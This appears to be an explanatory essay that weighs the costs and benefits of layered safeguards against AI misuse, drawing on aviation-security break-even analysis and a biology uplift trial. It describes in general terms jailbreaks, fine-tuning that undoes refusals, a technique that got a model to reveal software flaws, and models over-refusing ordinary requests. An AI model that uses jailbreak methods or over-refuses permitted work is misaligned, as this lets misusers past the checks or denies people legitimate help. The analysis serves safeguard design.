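# Are layered safeguards against AI misuse worth their costs?

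## The safeguards around a frontier model and the question of their worth

Frontier models are the most capable AI systems of their day. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep theirs on servers and sell access through a chat window or a programming interface that lets other firms build the model into their own products. Every request and reply passes through the company's systems, where the company can check it. A developer that publishes its model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) gives up most of that control, because anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without the checks.

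Safeguards exist because a capable model could help someone do serious damage. A report by the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit backed by the leading AI companies, names two main kinds of misuse: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and help with advanced cyberattacks. In both fields the knowledge is "dual-use", meaning that the same knowledge is needed for legitimate and harmful work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocks every question about toxins would have blocked these scientists' questions too.

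No developer claims that any single check is good enough. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described a set of mechanisms that are each imperfect but together make a model very hard to misuse, an approach known as defense in depth. OpenAI took the same approach in *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), arguing that cybersecurity touches nearly every field and no one category of safeguard can cover it. It still used the phrase a year later in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a misuser who has to get past every layer can't succeed through a hole in just one. But it provides no rule for when to stop adding layers, since any extra layer counts as more depth, however weak or expensive it is.

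### One request, from sign-up to review

A user might paste in a few thousand lines of code and ask a model to find the security holes, then write a program proving that one of them can be exploited. The request could come from a company's own security engineer before a product launch or from somebody planning to break into the company. The exact order differs between AI developers, but the request will go through roughly the following checks.

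**Account creation.** At this point the company has no request to examine, only what the person has chosen to disclose. It can compare the user's location with a list of sanctioned countries, or require proof of identity before unlocking certain abilities. It can turn the user away, or offer trusted access, meaning looser safeguards for people whose identity or institution it has checked. For instance, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as its general release, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic gives selected cyberdefenders the version without the cybersecurity blocks. If the engineer in the example is one of them, much of what follows does not apply.

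Users bear most of the burden of identity checks. In a separate brief on biological misuse, the Frontier Model Forum lists friction, loss of privacy and the exclusion of legitimate users who want to stay anonymous. It adds that stolen identities can defeat the checks and that a VPN (software that disguises a user's location) can defeat a country block. Some facts about a user are also hard to establish. When the US government ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026 to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 became available again on July 1.

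Next, an input classifier, which is a separate AI system, reads the request and scores how likely it is to be harmful. The Frontier Model Forum describes several ways to build one. An ordinary language model instructed to judge whether a text is harmful is the quickest to set up, but running it on every request takes a lot of computing and adds delay. A smaller model trained for this task usually needs less computing but takes longer to develop. A probe, a simple detector that reads the main model's internal signals, needs the least computing, but developers generally have to retrain it for each new version of the main model.

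Whatever the design, the company pays for the computing needed to screen every request, including the innocent ones, and users wait longer for responses. The main weakness is a lack of context. If a misuser splits a harmful project into harmless-looking steps, or spreads the steps over several accounts, a classifier that screens one exchange at a time may flag none of them.

**The model's own refusal.** If the classifier lets a request through, the model may still decline it. Developers teach the model to do this after the main training, by showing it examples of good refusals and rewarding the answers that human or AI judges prefer. Refusal training adds very little computation when the model is used, since the model has to process the request anyway. Its drawback is over-refusal, when a cautious model declines, say, an ordinary medical question.

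Refusal training changes what the model tends to do but does not remove its underlying abilities. A jailbreak, which is a way of phrasing or framing a request to get past the safeguards, can therefore bring those abilities back out. The Forum notes that where a company lets customers train the model further, a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo the refusals altogether. The model also cannot check who is asking. If the user in the example writes that the code's owner has approved the test, the model has to accept or reject that claim without verifying it. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its newer model Mythos 5.1 accepted such claims somewhat more readily than another of its models, Opus 5.

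A second classifier, the output classifier, can read the reply as the model writes it and cut it off partway. This catches some requests that looked innocent but led to a plainly harmful answer. The crudest response to a flag is to block the answer. The system can instead use a fallback, handing the flagged request to a less capable model. Fable 5 does this. At launch, its flagged requests went to the older Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic says it tells users each time this happens. A fallback serves legitimate users better than a refusal, but they still get a weaker model than the one they chose. It also depends on the weaker model being safe to use for the same question.

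The example request would probably fail here, at least in part. According to Anthropic's published list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers cover, they should block the second half of the request, which is to write exploits. It is less clear whether they would block the first half, which is to search for flaws. They should block searches for flaws that other widely available models cannot find, and they stop a large fraction of searches for easier ones.

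**Account monitoring.** The safeguards described so far act within seconds. Afterwards, automated systems and human reviewers can search an account's whole history for patterns that no single exchange reveals, such as a user asking about the same forbidden subject in a different way every day. They can warn the user, close the account or, in severe cases, contact the police, but they cannot take back an answer the user already has.

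Monitoring for misuse requires keeping records, which reduces customers' privacy. For its most capable models, Anthropic now keeps all traffic for 30 days, including that of business customers. It says that it will not train models on the data, that it logs every time a person looks at it, and that it deletes nearly all of it after that. Still, every customer loses some privacy so that the company can find the few who misuse the models. The company also has to pay human reviewers, who are slow but better than software at judging ambiguous cases.

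Monitoring and classifiers also reinforce each other. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for most harmful requests in a field. Its stated aim is to make the remaining ones so slow and costly to develop that it can spot the attempt before anyone uses the method at scale. A classifier that only delays an attacker is therefore much more valuable when someone is watching the account in the meantime.

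### False alarms and misses

A safeguard can err by flagging or blocking a legitimate request or account (a false positive) or by missing a harmful one (a false negative).

Classifiers typically produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which the system acts. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also flags more innocent ones. As a hypothetical example, suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful. At one setting, the classifier catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, or about 10,000 legitimate requests. At a stricter setting, it catches 97 and wrongly flags 5 percent, or about 50,000. The stricter setting therefore adds about 40,000 false alarms to catch seven more harmful requests, or roughly 5,700 for each one. Even at the looser setting, fewer than one in a hundred flagged requests is harmful. This is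 mostly because misuse is so rare, and a classifier that performs very well in laboratory tests can still produce mostly false alarms in use.

The threshold cannot be set on technical grounds alone, because it depends on how much harm the catches prevent. Seven catches may be worth 40,000 false alarms if each catch prevents a catastrophe and each false alarm delays somebody by half a minute, but they are not worth it if the seven people could have found the same answer in a textbook.

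Anthropic deliberately sets strict thresholds for its safeguards. It sorts cybersecurity requests into four bands (prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign), and its classifier covers the dangerous bands plus some requests that are probably fine. Anthropic calls this extra coverage the safety margin, and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A minor jailbreak may then get a user into the margin without reaching anything dangerous, but the margin also disrupts people doing routine work. In June 2026, after researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have withheld, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops the technique in over 99 percent of cases. It acknowledged that the new classifier also flags more harmless coding and debugging.

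The trade-off between false alarms and misses is fixed only for a given classifier. A better classifier can reduce both, but developing one takes research time. For Fable 5's biology safeguards, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules from which the classifier learns, with advice from outside experts, and then retrained it. The new version raises far fewer false alarms. Anthropic says it still generally triggers on harmful material, but gave a figure only for false alarms, not for misses. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate classifier and how much from a more lenient standard.

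Anthropic counts a false positive when the classifier fires on something outside its intended scope. Professional virology is inside that scope, so when Fable 5 hands a vaccine researcher's question to a weaker model, Anthropic counts the result as correct, even though the researcher has lost the use of the better model. An assessment of a layer's drawbacks should include every legitimate request it blocks, whether or not the company meant to block it.

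### What one more layer adds

There is little doubt that safeguards help. It is harder for a company that already has several layers to judge whether one more would prevent enough expected harm to justify the extra computing and staff, the loss of privacy and the legitimate work it would block. The layer's marginal value is the expected harm it prevents minus these drawbacks, and analysts of passenger screening have a short formula for it. A company thinking of removing a layer faces the same question in reverse.

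It can be hard to tell from test results whether layered safeguards are worthwhile, as a test of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shows. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity group SecureBio tested the model with its full set of safeguards, with the biology classifiers switched off, and with no biology safeguards. An early version with the classifiers off rarely refused a set of requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every time. But every version with the full set of safeguards had already refused all of these requests.

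The repair took refusals from rare to universal when the model was tested alone, but it changed nothing when the full system was tested. Neither result measures the repair's marginal value, which depends on which requests get past the classifiers in real use and how many of those the repaired model would refuse. The benchmark contained no such requests, because the full system stopped everything in it. A trick that fools the classifiers may well fool the model too (known as correlated failure), in which case the repair adds less than the model's perfect score suggests.

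The downsides of safeguards are easy to misjudge because they depend on the alternative used for comparison. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and Anthropic defends this by saying the alternative was to delay the release for all users by weeks or months while it refined the classifier. The broad block looks like a small sacrifice compared with that delay, since it let everyone else have the model sooner, but a large one compared with a release with a narrower block. The fair comparison is with what Anthropic would otherwise have done, which only Anthropic knows. Staff time is hard to assess for a similar reason. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of people working on Fable 5's safeguards by moving staff from other teams, and the loss includes whatever they would otherwise have built.

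Airport security is a useful comparison because there, too, attackers are extremely rare, the checks come one after another, and adversaries study them and adapt. The differences are large, though. An airport that wants a better scanner has to buy one for every lane, whereas Anthropic had its new classifier ready within weeks of the Amazon report and could apply it to all Fable 5 users at once. But a working jailbreak can spread as easily as a patch, and a user whose request fails can usually try again, unlike someone caught with a bomb. Attackers may also have other models to use. When Anthropic repeated the Amazon researchers' work on rival systems, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, since it was trying to get its model back on sale. If the finding is right, blocking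 those requests on Fable 5 did very little to stop an attacker who was willing to switch.

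## How analysts of passenger screening price a single layer

The formula for judging one more layer comes mostly from Mark Stewart, a civil engineer at the University of Newcastle in Australia, and John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Since 2008 they have published a series of studies of American aviation security. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints at US airports, lists about 20 "layers of security" between a terrorist and an airliner. Mueller and Stewart argue in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) that even one guard at one building makes people slightly safer, so a security measure should be judged by whether the gain is worth the money.

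### The formula

In Stewart and Mueller's method, the yearly net benefit of a layer is

net benefit = p × L × ΔR − C

Here p is the yearly chance of an attack that would succeed without the layer, and L is the loss from such an attack, including deaths, damage and economic disruption. ΔR, the risk reduction, is the share of the risk that the layer removes given the layers already in place. C is the layer's yearly cost. Suppose a $10 billion attack has a 10 percent chance of happening each year and a new layer would remove 5 percent of that risk. The layer then prevents $50 million of expected loss a year, so it is worth buying at $20 million a year but not at $80 million.

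Including deaths in L requires a dollar value for a life, and Stewart and Mueller's later studies use $6.5 million. Many people find this distasteful. The security technologist Bruce Schneier, who recommended their first study to his readers, answered that societies implicitly value lives in dollars whenever they set a speed limit or ban a pesticide. In *Cost/Benefit Analysis of Airline Security*, he saw value in doing it openly.

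The hardest term to estimate is p, because attacks are rare and nobody knows what terrorists are planning. Stewart and Mueller get around this by setting the net benefit to zero and solving for p:

p × L × ΔR = C, so p = C / (L × ΔR)

This is the break-even probability. For the $20 million layer it is $20 million / ($10 billion × 0.05), or 4 percent a year. An official who thinks an attack is more likely than that should buy the layer. If the official is more confident about the probability of an attack than about how much the layer reduces risk, the same equation gives the smallest risk reduction that would justify the cost, which is 2 percent when p is 10 percent. The break-even probability can exceed 100 percent because p is really a rate, so 240 percent means 2.4 attacks a year.

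Analysts can also divide benefits by costs instead of subtracting costs from benefits. Stewart and Mueller (2014), in *Cost-benefit analysis of airport security*, warn that this ratio can mislead when used to rank layers, since a very cheap layer can have a high ratio while preventing very little harm. A $1 million layer that prevents $5 million of harm has a ratio of 5, and a $100 million layer that prevents $200 million has a ratio of 2, but the second leaves society $100 million better off and the first only $4 million. The paper also adds a term for side benefits, such as a drop in ordinary crime at the airport.

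### Cockpit doors against air marshals

Stewart and Mueller's first comparison covered two defenses against a repeat of the September 11 attacks: hardened cockpit doors, which regulators made compulsory by 2003, and the Federal Air Marshal Service, whose armed officers fly among the passengers. According to their *Assessing the Risks, Costs and Benefits of United States Aviation Security Measures* (2008), the doors cost about $40 million a year and the marshals about $900 million, including nearly $200 million that airlines lose by giving them free seats.

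Stewart and Mueller based their risk reductions on assumptions, not measurements. They assumed that the new security measures, working together, would stop every attempted hijacking. They credited half of this to everything that happens before boarding and split the other half equally, at 16.67 percent each, among the cockpit doors, the marshals, and the passengers and crew, who since 2001 can be expected to fight back. But a marshal can stop a hijacking only if one is aboard. They put the chance of that at one in ten, a generous estimate, and so cut the marshals' share to 1.67 percent.

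By these figures, the doors cost $2.4 million a year for each percentage point of risk removed, and the marshals cost $539 million, about 225 times as much. The 16.67 percent is close to arbitrary, but it doesn't affect this ratio. The marshals cost 22.5 times as much as the doors and cover a tenth of the flights, and 22.5 divided by a tenth is 225. To match the doors' cost per percentage point, a marshal on board would have to be 225 times as effective as a hardened door.

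The 16.67 percent does matter when each measure has to meet a fixed standard. In 2008 Stewart and Mueller used cost per life saved instead of the net-benefit formula. They assumed that without the new measures, an attack on the scale of September 11 would happen every ten years, killing about 300 people a year on average. On that assumption, the doors save 50 lives a year at $800,000 each, and the marshals save five at $180 million each. US regulators typically accept $1 million to $10 million per life saved. The doors would still meet that standard if they removed only 1.33 percent of the risk. The marshals would fail it even if no other measure worked, because they are on only one flight in ten and would still cost $30 million per life saved.

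A layer's risk reduction also depends on the other layers around it. When Stewart and Mueller raised the share stopped before boarding from 50 to 80 percent, the risk reduction from the same doors fell from 16.67 to 6.67 percent, and their cost per life saved rose to $2 million.

### Multiplying the layers

Dividing up a fixed 100 percent is a crude way to estimate what a layer adds. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, replaced it with a chain. A hijacker has to get past every layer, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of getting past each one. They gave each of eleven pre-boarding layers a 10 percent chance of stopping the plot, passengers 5 percent, the flight crew 10 percent, other police officers who happen to be aboard 1 percent, and the cockpit door 75 percent:

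0.9¹¹ × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.25 ≈ 0.066

With the existing measures, about 93 percent of hijackings therefore fail. Stewart and Mueller then assessed three additions separately. One was a secondary barrier, a lightweight gate that blocks the way to the cockpit while the door is open for a meal or a toilet break. The others were the air marshals and a program that trains volunteer pilots to carry guns.

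The analysts assumed that the barrier would stop 75 percent of the hijackers who reached it, but it removes only about 5 percent of the total risk because so little is left for it to remove. They used a loss of $50 billion, which is between the roughly $10 billion that an attack like the one on the Pentagon would cost and an upper estimate of $100 billion for one plane.

| Measure | Yearly cost | Risk reduction | Break-even probability |
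|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary barriers | $13.5 million | 5% | 0.5% a year (one attack in 200 years) |
| Armed pilots | $22 million | 2% | 2% a year (one in 50 years) |
| Air marshals | $1.2 billion | 1% | 240% a year (2.4 attacks a year) |
| Barriers, twice the budget for armed pilots, a quarter of the budget for marshals | $357.5 million | 6% | 12% a year (one in eight years) |

Stewart and Mueller slightly overstate the marshals' effectiveness by rounding their best estimate of the risk reduction up from 0.6 percent to 1 percent. At 0.6 percent, the break-even is four attacks a year.

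The last row is the paper's proposal. Keeping the marshals at full strength alongside the other two measures would cost another $900 million a year and, by the paper's estimate, remove another 0.1 percent of the risk. The formula gives a break-even of 18 attacks a year for that extra spending alone.

Because the loss from an attack and the risk reduction from each measure are uncertain, Stewart and Mueller recalculated the break-even attack probabilities using high and low values for both. The barriers' break-even stayed between 0.1 and 4.5 percent a year. The armed pilots' ranged from 0.3 to 22 percent, so the case for them is weaker if an attack would do only $10 billion of damage. The marshals' break-even was 30 percent even with a $200 billion loss and a 2 percent risk reduction.

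The paper defines p as the chance of an attack that would succeed if the measure were missing. But the barrier's 5 percent risk reduction (ΔR) is a share of all attempted hijackings, including the 93 percent that other layers would have stopped, so p has to include those attempts too. If we count only the attacks that would beat every other layer, the barrier's risk reduction is 75 percent and its break-even is about 0.04 percent a year, while the marshals' risk reduction is 24 percent. Either way of counting is fine, but taking p from one and ΔR from the other misstates the layer's value by a factor of 15. An AI company could make this mistake by multiplying the misuse that got through its safeguards by the share of all attempts that a new classifier would stop.

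### Ranges instead of single numbers

After a passenger tried to blow up an airliner with explosives hidden in his underwear on Christmas Day 2009, the TSA sped up its purchase of full-body scanners. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Advanced Imaging Technology Full Body Scanners*, Stewart and Mueller (2011) estimated that 1,800 machines would cost $1.2 billion a year. They estimated the loss from a successful attack at between $2 billion, roughly the value of 300 lives, and $50 billion, if the attack also seriously damaged the economy.

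Stewart and Mueller estimated the risk reduction with the same kind of chain. They gave each of ten existing pre-boarding layers a 10 percent chance of catching the bomber, passengers and crew a 50 percent chance of intervening, the bomb a 25 percent chance of failing, and the plane a 25 percent chance of surviving the explosion. Together these defeat 90.2 percent of plots. They then gave the scanners a 50 percent chance of defeating the plot at each of three points: getting the bomb aboard, detonating it (a bomber who fears the scanner may pick a less reliable detonator), and making it big enough to bring down the plane. This lowers the share of plots that succeed from 9.8 to 1.2 percent, a risk reduction of 8.6 percentage points. They settled on a range of 5 to 10 points.

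With the middle values, the break-even rate is $1.2 billion / ($26 billion × 0.075), or 61.5 percent a year, which is one attempted bombing from a US airport about every 20 months. The underwear bomber would not count because he boarded abroad.

Stewart and Mueller then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values for the loss and the risk reduction and counts how often the benefits exceed the cost. They repeated it with three different assumptions about which values were most likely. Depending on the assumption, the scanners have a 50 percent chance of being worth their cost at between 0.63 and 0.91 attacks a year, and a 90 percent chance at between 1.6 and 3.3. Below about 0.34 attacks a year, the chance is at most 10 percent. Somebody who expects one attack a year should probably buy the scanners but should not be confident that they are worth it, and the single figure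 of 61.5 percent does not show this uncertainty.

TSA eventually published its own break-even estimate in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), a rule it issued after a federal appeals court ordered it to open the scanner program to public comment. According to a summary by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), TSA calculated that the scanners would have to prevent one attack every 5.25 to 23.5 years, depending on the size of the plane. Stewart and Mueller's break-even of one attack every 20 months is for attempted attacks, not prevented ones. If the scanners stop 7.5 percent of attempts, their rate, equal to about 61.5 attempts a century, means one prevented attack about every 22 years, which is inside TSA's range.

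The two analyses still disagree about the inputs. TSA counted only the direct costs of an attack, which makes the scanners look less worthwhile. It also reported a total cost of $1.44 billion for 2008 to 2014, or about $206 million a year. Using that figure in Stewart and Mueller's formula, with their other numbers unchanged, cuts the break-even from 61.5 percent to about 11 percent. The $206 million is probably too low for the full program, because the average includes years when few scanners were running. Even so, the choice of cost figure can change the break-even almost sixfold, though cost ought to be the easiest of the four terms to estimate.

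### A price for nearly every layer

The most complete of these studies covers bombs that passengers carry on board. Stewart and Mueller (2018), in *Risk and economic assessment of U.S. aviation security for passenger-borne bomb attacks*, included 16 of TSA's layers and added two that no agency runs, which are the chance that the bomb is a dud and the chance that the plane survives. Because they had little data, they described each layer's chance of stopping the plot in words and then converted the words into numbers, with "almost certainly not" becoming 5 percent and "probably not" 25 percent. In their model, the 18 layers together stop 93.1 percent of attempts. They calculated each layer's risk reduction by removing that layer and recalculating the total.

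This time they also estimated p, at 15 percent a year. Two bombers had tried to bring down US-bound planes since 2001, so they divided two by 16 years and rounded up. They set the loss at $25 billion. For the costs, they estimated the share of each layer's budget that goes to stopping bombers rather than hijackers, and to disrupting plots rather than deterring them. The break-evens in the last column below follow from their figures.

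| Layer | Cost assigned to stopping bombs | Risk reduction | Benefit per $1 of cost | Break-even probability (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers and cabin crew | $0.75 million | 2.8% | $140 | 0.1% |
| FBI, police and joint task forces | $125 million | 2.3% | $0.69 | 22% |
| Mobile security teams | $20 million | 0.37% | $0.69 | 22% |
| Bomb-sniffing dogs | $32 million | 0.37% | $0.44 | 35% |
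| No-fly list and pre-screening | $45 million | 0.37% | $0.31 | 49% |
| Checkpoints and document checks | $900 million | 3.5% | $0.15 | 103% |
| Intelligence | $362.5 million | 1.2% | $0.12 | 121% |
| Air marshals | $105.5 million | 0.07% | $0.02 | 603% |

No layer below the table's first row returns a dollar of benefit for each dollar of cost. Stewart and Mueller still call the police, the mobile teams and the dogs acceptable, but only because they accept any layer that returns at least 33 cents on the dollar. That threshold follows a rule they borrow from British safety regulation, under which an organization should adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

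Each price in the table also assumes that all the other layers stay in place. By the study's figures, the separate contributions of the twelve pre-boarding layers add up to a risk reduction of a little over 9 percentage points. Removing all twelve at once would raise the risk by about 16 points, because none would be left to catch what the others missed. An agency that used the table to cut every layer with a poor score would lose more security than the table suggests. To avoid this, it would have to recalculate after each cut before considering the next.

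### Guesses about effectiveness

Stewart and Mueller admit that their risk reductions are educated guesses, which is the most obvious objection to their work, but say they chose guesses that favor the measures under test. In the hijacking study, for example, they assumed that each pre-boarding layer stops only 10 percent of plots, although other researchers estimated about 50 percent or more for checkpoint screening alone. A weak checkpoint leaves more risk for the marshals to remove, yet the marshals still failed the test. Changing the guesses also had little effect on the overall result. In the 2018 study, halving the effectiveness of every pre-boarding layer lowered the share of bombings that fail only from 93.1 to 85.6 percent.

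The total is stable because, with 18 layers in the chain, no single guess has much effect on the product. But the estimated value of each layer depends almost directly on the guess about that layer. Stewart and Mueller gave the dogs and the no-fly list the same 5 percent chance of stopping a plot, and the dogs pass while the no-fly list falls just short only because the dogs cost $13 million less. The method is precise enough to separate cockpit doors from air marshals, but not the dogs from the no-fly list.

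Outsiders had to guess partly because the government kept its estimates secret. The Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, complained that TSA's scanner proposal had neither an estimate of risk reduction nor a break-even analysis. Harper, Mueller and Stewart (2013), in *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology*, objected that TSA had classified its risk-reduction analysis without good reason. TSA (2010) had defended the scanners by pointing to what they found, including drug packets smaller than a thumbprint and small non-metallic weapons. These finds are decent evidence that the scanners detect things, but they don't establish ΔR, which also depends on how many bombers caught by a scanner would have failed anyway.

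AI companies have less excuse than analysts of passenger screening for guessing at a layer's effect, because they can run large numbers of test attacks on their safeguards with and without that layer.

### Attackers who choose

Engineers can estimate the chance of a flood from records of past floods, but terrorists read the news and change their plans. Some risk analysts have argued that probabilities are therefore the wrong tool for studying terrorism. Stewart and Mueller answer that many terrorists are neither very clever nor very adaptable, and that their targets are close to random to anyone trying to predict them. They also use the break-even approach, which leaves the decision-maker to judge how likely an attack is.

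Analysts still have to compare the break-even with the real threat, and the record of past attacks is a poor guide to that threat. The p in the formula is the chance of an attack without the layer, but the record comes from years when the layer was in place and may have deterred attackers. Stewart and Mueller dismiss the marshals partly because nobody observes anything like 2.4 attacks a year, but the marshals were flying during those years. Even so, deterrence probably doesn't explain the whole difference between 2.4 attacks a year and the number observed. Marshals have told GAO that deterring attacks is one of their main contributions, but according to an article from the Cato Institute, GAO pointed out that they had no evidence of averting any. If a layer's break-even were lower, say 5 percent a year, a decade without attacks would be little evidence of whether the real threat was above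 or below it.

The 2018 study considers only attackers who were not deterred. It assigns half of most layers' costs to deterrence but does not estimate what deterrence is worth. Stewart and Mueller also tested two ways a terrorist group might adapt. If the group tricks an innocent passenger into carrying the bomb, so that intelligence, police and watch lists all fail, the share of attacks stopped falls from 93.1 to 88.6 percent. It recovers to 91.2 percent if the bomb then needs a timer or pressure trigger that is more likely to fail. If an airport employee hands over the bomb after the checkpoint, the share is 88.3 percent, which raises the attacker's chance of success from about one in 15 to about one in nine.

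Stewart and Mueller add that the terrorists' most sensible adaptation would be to attack something other than airliners. Their formula doesn't account for this, because it counts the whole loss from every attack a layer stops as a benefit. If the terrorists bomb a train station instead, the benefit is only the difference between the two losses. Displacement therefore makes nearly every layer in these studies look better than it is.

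### Risk aversion and very large losses

The formula is risk-neutral, meaning that a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion counts the same as losing $1 billion for certain. Most people aren't risk-neutral about their own money, so they buy insurance. Stewart and Mueller argue that governments should be risk-neutral anyway because they can absorb a large loss, unlike a family whose house burns down. Risk neutrality is also the US government's official guidance for cost-benefit analysis. Stewart and Mueller suspect that much apparent prudence is a failure to think about probability. In *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, Mueller and Stewart (2011) accuse officials of fixing on the worst case and neglecting how unlikely it is.

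Some experimental evidence supports this. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) found that when people set priorities for anti-terrorism budgets or blamed officials after an attack, they went by how severe and upsetting the attack was and largely ignored how likely it was. An official who expects to be judged that way has a personal reason to overspend.

In *Aviation Security, Risk Assessment, and Risk Aversion for Public Decisionmaking* (2013), Stewart and Mueller also tested how much risk aversion it would take to justify the marshals. They replaced dollars with utility, a scale on which each additional billion of losses counts for more than the last, and ran a Monte Carlo simulation of the uncertain inputs. A risk-neutral decision-maker preferred to add the secondary barriers and drop the marshals at every attack probability they tried. A very risk-averse one had a 48 percent chance of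 preferring to keep the marshals, even with only a 1 percent chance of attack per year.

According to the study, few if any government agencies are that risk-averse. In a related paper, *Homeland security*, Stewart, Ellingwood and Mueller (2011) tried to infer how risk-averse agencies are from the measures they adopt, such as $75 billion a year of homeland security spending. The 48 percent can support either side, since it implies that keeping the marshals requires extreme risk aversion but is not an arithmetic mistake for someone that risk-averse. The case for the barriers doesn't require extreme risk aversion, because they had a better than 90 percent chance of being worth their cost at an attack probability of 6 percent a year.

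The 33-cent rule in the 2018 study makes a smaller allowance for the same worry. British regulators sometimes let costs reach ten times the benefits, which would lower the threshold to 10 cents of benefit per dollar spent. The checkpoints and intelligence would then pass, at 15 and 12 cents, but the marshals would still fail, at 2 cents.

The argument for risk neutrality is that governments can absorb the loss. That is reasonable for a $50 billion attack on a country as rich as the United States, but much less convincing for a loss that no government could absorb, such as a deliberately caused pandemic. Even under risk neutrality, a larger loss can reverse the verdict on a layer, because the break-even attack rate falls in proportion as L rises. A layer that costs as much as the marshals and reduces risk by 1 percent breaks even at 2.4 attacks a year if each attack costs $50 billion. If each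 attack costs $5 trillion, it breaks even at 0.024 attacks a year, or about one every 42 years.

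## How much harm a safeguard could prevent

Someone building a weapon can avoid an AI model's classifier by getting help elsewhere, whereas a hijacker has to get through the cockpit door no matter where he learned to hijack planes. Blocking the model's answer therefore prevents no harm if a textbook and a search engine would have served just as well.

Together, a model's safeguards can prevent only the harm that the model would add without them. That harm depends on the model's uplift, which is how much it improves a misuser's chance of success over the other means available. Suppose 2 in 1,000 serious attempts at some attack succeed today, and 5 in 1,000 would succeed with an unprotected model. Perfect safeguards would bring the number back to 2, so all the layers together can't reduce the risk by more than 60 percent. The main exception is reporting a user to the police, which can stop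 someone who never needed the model.

Researchers usually measure uplift against an internet search without AI. That made sense when no other model could help much. A company adding a layer in late 2026 should instead compare its model with whatever a blocked user would turn to next, which might be a textbook, someone with training, an older model, a rival's model or an open-weight one. Anthropic used this stricter standard in August 2026, when it wrote that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "capabilities they could not find anywhere else".

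Under the stricter standard, if two companies sell equally capable models, each can truthfully say that its own safeguards prevent nothing, because a misuser would switch to the other model. If both companies drop their safeguards for this reason, the misuser gets the full uplift from either model. Regulators, or companies negotiating an industry agreement, should therefore count the harm that the two sets of safeguards prevent together.

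### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

The best evidence on whether models help beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Most of the team work at Active Site, a nonprofit that tests AI in biology. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to complete five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy.

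The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who graded the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four of the 77 people with models finished the three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 percent). The models may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with them and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The model group also finished that task about six days sooner, and a larger share of that group reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and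 estimated that models make success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

The trial found no significant difference, but it was too small to rule out uplift. Only nine people finished the core tasks. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial does make it unlikely that mid-2025 models could turn beginners into competent virologists. If the estimated 1.4-fold increase in success held for whole attacks, about 29 percent of successes among model users would be due to the model, and safeguards could prevent at most that share. The share would be 62 percent at the top of the estimate's range and zero at the bottom.

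The models helped so little partly because of how people used them. Two in five people in the model group never uploaded a photo of their work, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. These results fit a popular explanation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, or skill acquired only by practice.

But bad advice from the models seems to have mattered too. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reexamined the chat transcripts and notebooks for SecureBio and the research organization RAND. In a DNA assembly task, the original analysis had counted 56 members of the model group as choosing the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, so most seemed to have failed at the hands-on work. But according to the notebooks, only 29 had used the right materials with the right method. The success rate for the hands-on work was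 therefore as high as 41 percent, not 21 percent. It could be lower for the others, since people who chose the wrong materials may also have been worse at the hands-on work.

The difference matters for safeguards because newer models can fix bad advice much more easily than they can teach people to handle a pipette. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to biological misuse takes only basic laboratory skills, and that society therefore shouldn't count on inexperience to stop it.

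A trial like this is out of date almost as soon as it ends. One of its authors, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), said it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and that four new frontier models came out while it ran. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year. Companies would accept somewhat more risk between trials, since they can tighten the safeguards if a trial finds a problem, though only on models they host and not on those whose weights they have published.

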